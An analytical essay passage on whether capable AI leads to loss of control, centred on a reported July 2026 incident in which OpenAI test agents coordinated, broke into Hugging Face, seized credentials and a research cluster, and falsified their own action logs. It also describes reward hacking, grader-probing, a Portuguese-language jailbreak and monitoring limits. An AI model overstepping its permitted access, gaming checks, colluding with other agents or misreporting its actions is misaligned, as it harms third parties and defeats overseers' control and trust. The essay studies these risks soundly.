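Most of the other dangers also gave people several chances to respond. Refinery workers died decades before regulators acted on lead, and scientists could measure the ozone layer as it thinned and later as it began to recover. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power. Whether people will get comparable warnings about AI depends on how the systems behave as they become more capable. AI Impacts cautions that if a single system could cause a global disaster, even rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough. A commenter on the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* says historical analogies miss unprecedented change. That objection would rule out both reassuring and alarming comparisons, but several of the obstacles in these cases, such as concentrated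 profits and disputed evidence, are already present in AI.

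## Whether more capable systems mean loss of control

The last premise of the ladder argument is that past some threshold developers will lose control of the AI they build, and that the result will be catastrophe. If they kept control, a race could still end well. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and attacked another company, and investigators have published enough of the record to compare the theory with what happened.

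### Why the threshold could stay hidden

Developers train a model by rewarding what it does, and very different aims can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but it is harder to spot in more capable models. One OpenAI agent, told to recreate a piece of software, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that attempts to search for hidden files or grading code had become more common during one training run, which went on to reinforce them.

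Testing can miss such habits because they are rare. If a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the developer then launches 30,000 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one will do it. Tests are also less informative if a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. OpenAI's agents often reasoned about how a program would grade their work, and a model that behaves well because of the grader may behave differently without one.

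People may also get only one attempt to keep control of more capable systems, as MIRI argues. Studying weaker systems can't directly test this part of the premise, because people have recovered from every AI failure studied so far.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. Starting on 8 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work in isolation.

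*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, describes what happened next. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could find it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, whose platform serves millions of AI developers. Some 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

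The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of finishing a task, so that the group could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's results alone.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. In their written reasoning, the agents stated that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag, and they mainly attacked Hugging Face for clues about that check. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so days of intrusion gained them nothing. Early explanations of the agents' motive were therefore incomplete. In July, KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*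 reported that Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University had compared the episode to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. OpenAI still describes a search for solutions as a main cause.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack soon joined in. A few declined, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another paused over the same concern, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO".

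The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. These were small, obvious attempts to fool the scoring program, not people. But human investigators rely on the same records, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed subtler falsification.

The known harm was small compared with the access the agents gained. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to such tests, and that it found no changes to its public models or software. The agents also obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's production systems. By 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

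Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, spent six days at OpenAI without pay, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They had too much text to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of it. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but aren't confident that they would have. They checked the overall scale of the activity against the message board and the transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of both.

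### Engineering failure or partial loss of control?

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject the idea that the agents went rogue. They see a series of ordinary failures by people and find no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents. Their timeline is embarrassing for OpenAI:

- **26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but shut nothing down.
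- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that stopping the tests was unnecessary.
- **5 to 7 July:** another alert revealed a serious breach of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing.
- **10 to 13 July:** the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **19 to 29 July:** a further alert led OpenAI to discover its own models' role. It shut down the research models on 23 July and found the last active copy six days later.

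Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident. In KTVU's report, the social scientist Hannes Cools points out that people decided to switch off particular safeguards. Both also object that talk of rogue machines lets a company avoid blame while advertising the power of its products.

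OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. The company had not given the test agents the protections that its customers' models have. When it later repeated such tests with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring tools using what it learned from the incident, and they may not recognise a different attack.

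OpenAI did not lose control as the ladder argument defines it, because it could still shut the agents down and did so. But for several days the agents acted against their instructions without the people responsible knowing, so the ability to shut them down was of little use during that time. This was a partial and temporary loss of control, caused by inattention and not by any ability of the agents to resist a shutdown.

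Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not what they did afterwards. An ordinary accounting program in the same poorly secured environment would not have attacked anyone. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, says companies have run this kind of test for years, and models are now capable enough for a failed test to do real damage. If he is right, more capable models make the same engineering mistakes more dangerous, and companies need better engineering to stay as safe as before.

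The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In Perrow's theory, small faults in a complicated, tightly connected system sometimes combine in unforeseen ways, so occasional accidents are inevitable however careful the operators are. An accident that is normal in this sense can still be cause for concern. Nuclear engineers can limit how bad an accident gets by limiting the fuel in a reactor, but nobody knows how to set a comparable limit on what a group of capable agents could do.

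The incident poses a problem for both sides of the dispute over the last premise. It counts against a single fatal step, because people had weeks of warning, the harm was limited, and they learned something from the failure. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of the warnings and failed to act on others, so a warning doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Nothing in the published accounts shows that pressure from rivals caused this neglect. It may have been bad management, which would also happen without a race.

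Other incidents suggest that the problem went beyond one badly run test. Anthropic's agents had also attacked outside systems, and further misbehaviour by OpenAI's models led to its September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders haven't seen Astra's test results in enough detail to compare it with earlier models. OpenAI caught the September problem much sooner than the July one, so it may have got better at detecting trouble even if its models had not improved.

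This improvement depends heavily on reading the models' reasoning. In July the agents wrote openly about cheating, even while they worked to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues saw no interest among the agents in disguising their reasoning. If the tools for reading it become less reliable, as Pachocki expects, investigators could have much less evidence about a similar episode with a later model.

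The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes a scale for loss of control, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of controlling AI are fundamentally compromised). The paper lists the Hugging Face breach as a sign of growing risk. The institute also ran exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The scale allows for degrees of lost control, unlike the ladder, which has a single fatal rung.

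### Can ordinary precautions keep up?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against the last premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to arrive slowly and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea.

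Their argument separates what a system can do from the power people give it. A company doesn't normally give an important job to a machine that has failed at minor ones. Carlsmith's reasoning about the market implies that a model that ignores instructions in small matters should lose customers long before anyone trusts it with a power station. This is a good answer to the fear that people will put an untested system in charge, but it doesn't cover systems that gain access nobody decided to give them, as the agents did in July.

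In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety depends on both the model and where and how people use it. The hundredfold fall in OpenAI's later tests strongly supports this. The same model can be much less dangerous in one setting than in another, so developers can reduce the danger in ways other than retraining.

However, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs a huge number of agents. If 4% of 30,000 agents would break the rules in an unprotected environment, a hundredfold reduction cuts the number from 1,200 to 12. Twelve failures may be manageable if each agent works alone, but in July a single agent's message started the board that the other 1,200 or so joined. Preventing agents from influencing one another may therefore be as important as making each one more reliable.

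Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is partly a prediction that people will keep AI under control, which depends on companies using the precautions they already have. In this case, one of the best-funded developers in the world had effective safeguards available and did not apply them. It has since made monitoring compulsory for much more of its research, and responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Industries often adopt precautions after an accident, but they can do so only as long as no accident is bad enough to prevent them from learning.

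### Does the danger need a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of their book, Collier objects that this makes sense only if AI leaps from harmless to overwhelming. If it improves step by step, researchers can study each system and use what they learn on the next. Collier adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but that models have spent years in between. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a sudden jump.

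Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied on the forum LessWrong that a slow approach would help but wouldn't provide a second chance. He compared the problem to an asteroid on course for Earth. People already know a lot about flying spacecraft, but if they have time for only one mission, they still get only one attempt. In his view, experience with weaker AI systems would likewise be useful practice, but on an easier problem. People would still get only one attempt with the first system able to take over the world, however gradually they reached it.

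Clara Collier answered Harms in the comments. She withdrew the most extreme version of her claim, which tied the book's case to a runaway intelligence explosion, but she still thinks the case needs a radical break between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. She thinks Harms assumes what he has to prove. A system that can take over the world can do so by definition, but it doesn't follow that every superintelligence could. Success would depend on the defences it met, including other AI systems, and on practical obstacles. For example, the takeover stories often involve new biological weapons, and biologists told her that making these would take many slow real-world experiments.

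Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Another participant in the discussion quoted an example from the book. Companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but as late as 2024 people could still get them by asking in Portuguese. The training had suppressed one way of expressing the knowledge without removing it. A more capable model might similarly develop forms of reasoning that its monitors were never trained to recognise. Collier replied that supervision has also worked well in many cases. She considers past failures a good reason for caution, but not proof that supervision must eventually fail.

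Suppose the first dangerous generation of AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If researchers learn enough to halve the risk with each further generation, the total risk never exceeds about 19%. If they learn only enough to keep it at 10% per generation, the total reaches 65% after ten generations. If the risk doubles each time because the problems get harder faster than people learn, the total passes 90% after four. Progress is gradual in all three cases, so the difference in total risk comes from how quickly safety knowledge improves relative to the danger, which is also the reason Amodei gives for slowing down.

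The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack developed gradually. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI found that both cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run. But the agents' abilities as a group changed within days, without any improvement in the model, because capable agents had found a way to pool their efforts. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal such a jump, so smooth progress in individual models doesn't rule out an abrupt increase in danger.

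Collier and her opponents are closer on policy than the exchange suggests. She says she would agree with a book arguing that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She disputes the claims that it certainly will and that nothing people now plan to do could prevent it. Her criticism does not apply to the weaker conclusion that the gains from better AI raise the risk of catastrophe without making it certain.

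### How partial safety could make a failure worse

Most people on both sides assume that safety work reduces the danger, even if not by enough. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that some of it could increase the danger. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so that she dies when she would otherwise have broken a few bones. A responsible bystander should refuse. For AI, the argument runs:

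1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to reach before its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If the premises are true, people shouldn't take such measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, to make readers decide which premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to aircraft checklists or sterile surgical instruments, because those don't make the next aircraft or operation more dangerous. They also distinguish their argument from Yudkowsky's, because theirs involves a danger that keeps growing and doesn't require superintelligence to appear at a single moment.

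Their argument fits the economics of the ladder well. Nobody would pay for a chatbot that insulted its users or an agent that deleted their files. Fixing such faults brings in customers, whose money pays for the next generation. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that investors provide more money if AI seems safe. In Bostrom's story, too, people took every reduction in ordinary accidents as a reason to build something more powerful.

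Optimists can reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can become. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. They compare this to aiming at a target, since one a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard to hit. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a single moment when the danger is ahead could be enough for people to lose control.

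An illustrative example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose AI can pass through ten levels of power, with the same chance of failure at each. A failure at the first level does one unit of damage. With each further level, the damage either rises by one unit or, like the ladder's payoffs, multiplies by five.

| Chance of failure at each level | Chance of any failure | Expected damage if the first failure ends development, rising by one per level | The same, multiplying by five | Expected damage if development continues after failures, rising by one per level |
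|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 3,200 | 27.5 |
| 25% | 94% | 3.2 | 50,000 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 65% | 3.0 | 97,000 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 78,000 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 22,000 | 0.6 |

In the third column, cutting the chance of failure from 50% to 25% raises the expected damage from 2.0 to 3.2, because a failure is still almost certain and now comes later. Larger safety improvements bring the damage down again. When damage multiplies by five, even a 1% chance of failure at each level is worse than a 50% chance, and the chance has to fall to about 0.13% before the expected damage is lower than at the start. This is the strongest case for the climb argument, although real damage can't keep multiplying once everyone is dead.

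The last column shows the opposite result: if people continue after every failure, each improvement in safety reduces the total damage. The climb argument therefore depends on whether a failure makes people stop. In reply to a related objection, Cappelen and colleagues say that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every later one. But they treat each climb as starting again from the ground, while AI developers resume from the level they had reached.

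The historical evidence is mixed on whether people stop developing a dangerous technology after something goes wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training for a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then resumed. The United States resumed its nuclear tests within a month of Castle Bravo. Neither event killed close to 10,000 people, and a deadlier disaster might have more effect, as when Chernobyl turned Italian voters against nuclear power. But anyone counting on a disaster to end AI development would have to expect one that is large enough to do so and that people would survive.

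Cappelen and colleagues admit that looking only at the first failure can mislead. They imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They think the AI case is less clear, because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones. That is possible, but it is a speculative reason to leave the first victims unprotected.

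Their most useful distinction is between chalk, which only helps a climber get higher, and handles fixed to the rock, which she can also grab as she falls. Handles may therefore be worth having even though the fall starts from a greater height. Training a chatbot to be pleasant is closer to chalk, since it makes the product easier to sell but does little to limit the damage if a more capable version fails. Isolated test environments, automatic shutdowns and protected weights are more like handles. Even these can encourage a company to continue, as OpenAI did once it had repaired its systems, so they work best with a limit on how far the company may go before the next check.

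The argument doesn't favour removing safeguards over stopping the growth in AI capability. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware, and a shift away from certain safety work as possible responses. If governments could enforce either of the first two, nobody would need to hope for an early accident. If they can't, and development will continue despite repeated failures, the last column of the table describes the situation better, and partial safety is well worth having.

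### Expert estimates of extinction

The largest survey of AI researchers' views on these risks is the one that Jones cites. AI Impacts conducted it in autumn 2023 among researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 2,800 responded, roughly 15% of those contacted. One group was asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its median answer was 5%. Another group was asked a narrower question, about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10%.

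Disaster by one particular route can't be more probable than disaster overall. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that wording affects the answers about as much as any settled opinion does. Mentioning loss of control may have brought a vivid story to mind. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are also different outcomes, and a respondent who feared only disempowerment would have raised the combined figure without expecting anyone to die.

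Other surveys asked about less extreme outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues cite one, reported in Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, in which 36% of researchers agreed or weakly agreed that AI could cause a disaster this century on the scale of a full nuclear war. Someone who thought the chance was 1% might reasonably have agreed that AI could do this, so the 36% can't be compared with a median probability.

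In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked about human extinction. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly converged.

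Each group has a weakness. AI specialists know the technology, but many chose the field because they were excited or worried about it, and building models doesn't train anyone to forecast what will happen to civilisation. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two and often have precedents. All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which might have raised the estimates by revealing how agents behave or lowered them by showing that people could recover.

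In a July 2024 essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, because they make speculation look like measurement. They are right that a 5% estimate here doesn't mean what it would in insurance, where a company can count past claims. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much danger to guard against, and if it does nothing, it acts as though the risk were small. The estimates do show that many people who know the technology best take the possibility seriously.

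Humanity's survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99.6% and the specialists 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Repeated measurements of smaller failures are more informative. Developers can measure how often agents exceed their permissions, how long people take to notice, and whether both figures improve from one generation to the next. OpenAI has published some of these numbers for a single incident, but no developer yet reports them regularly in a form that outsiders can check.
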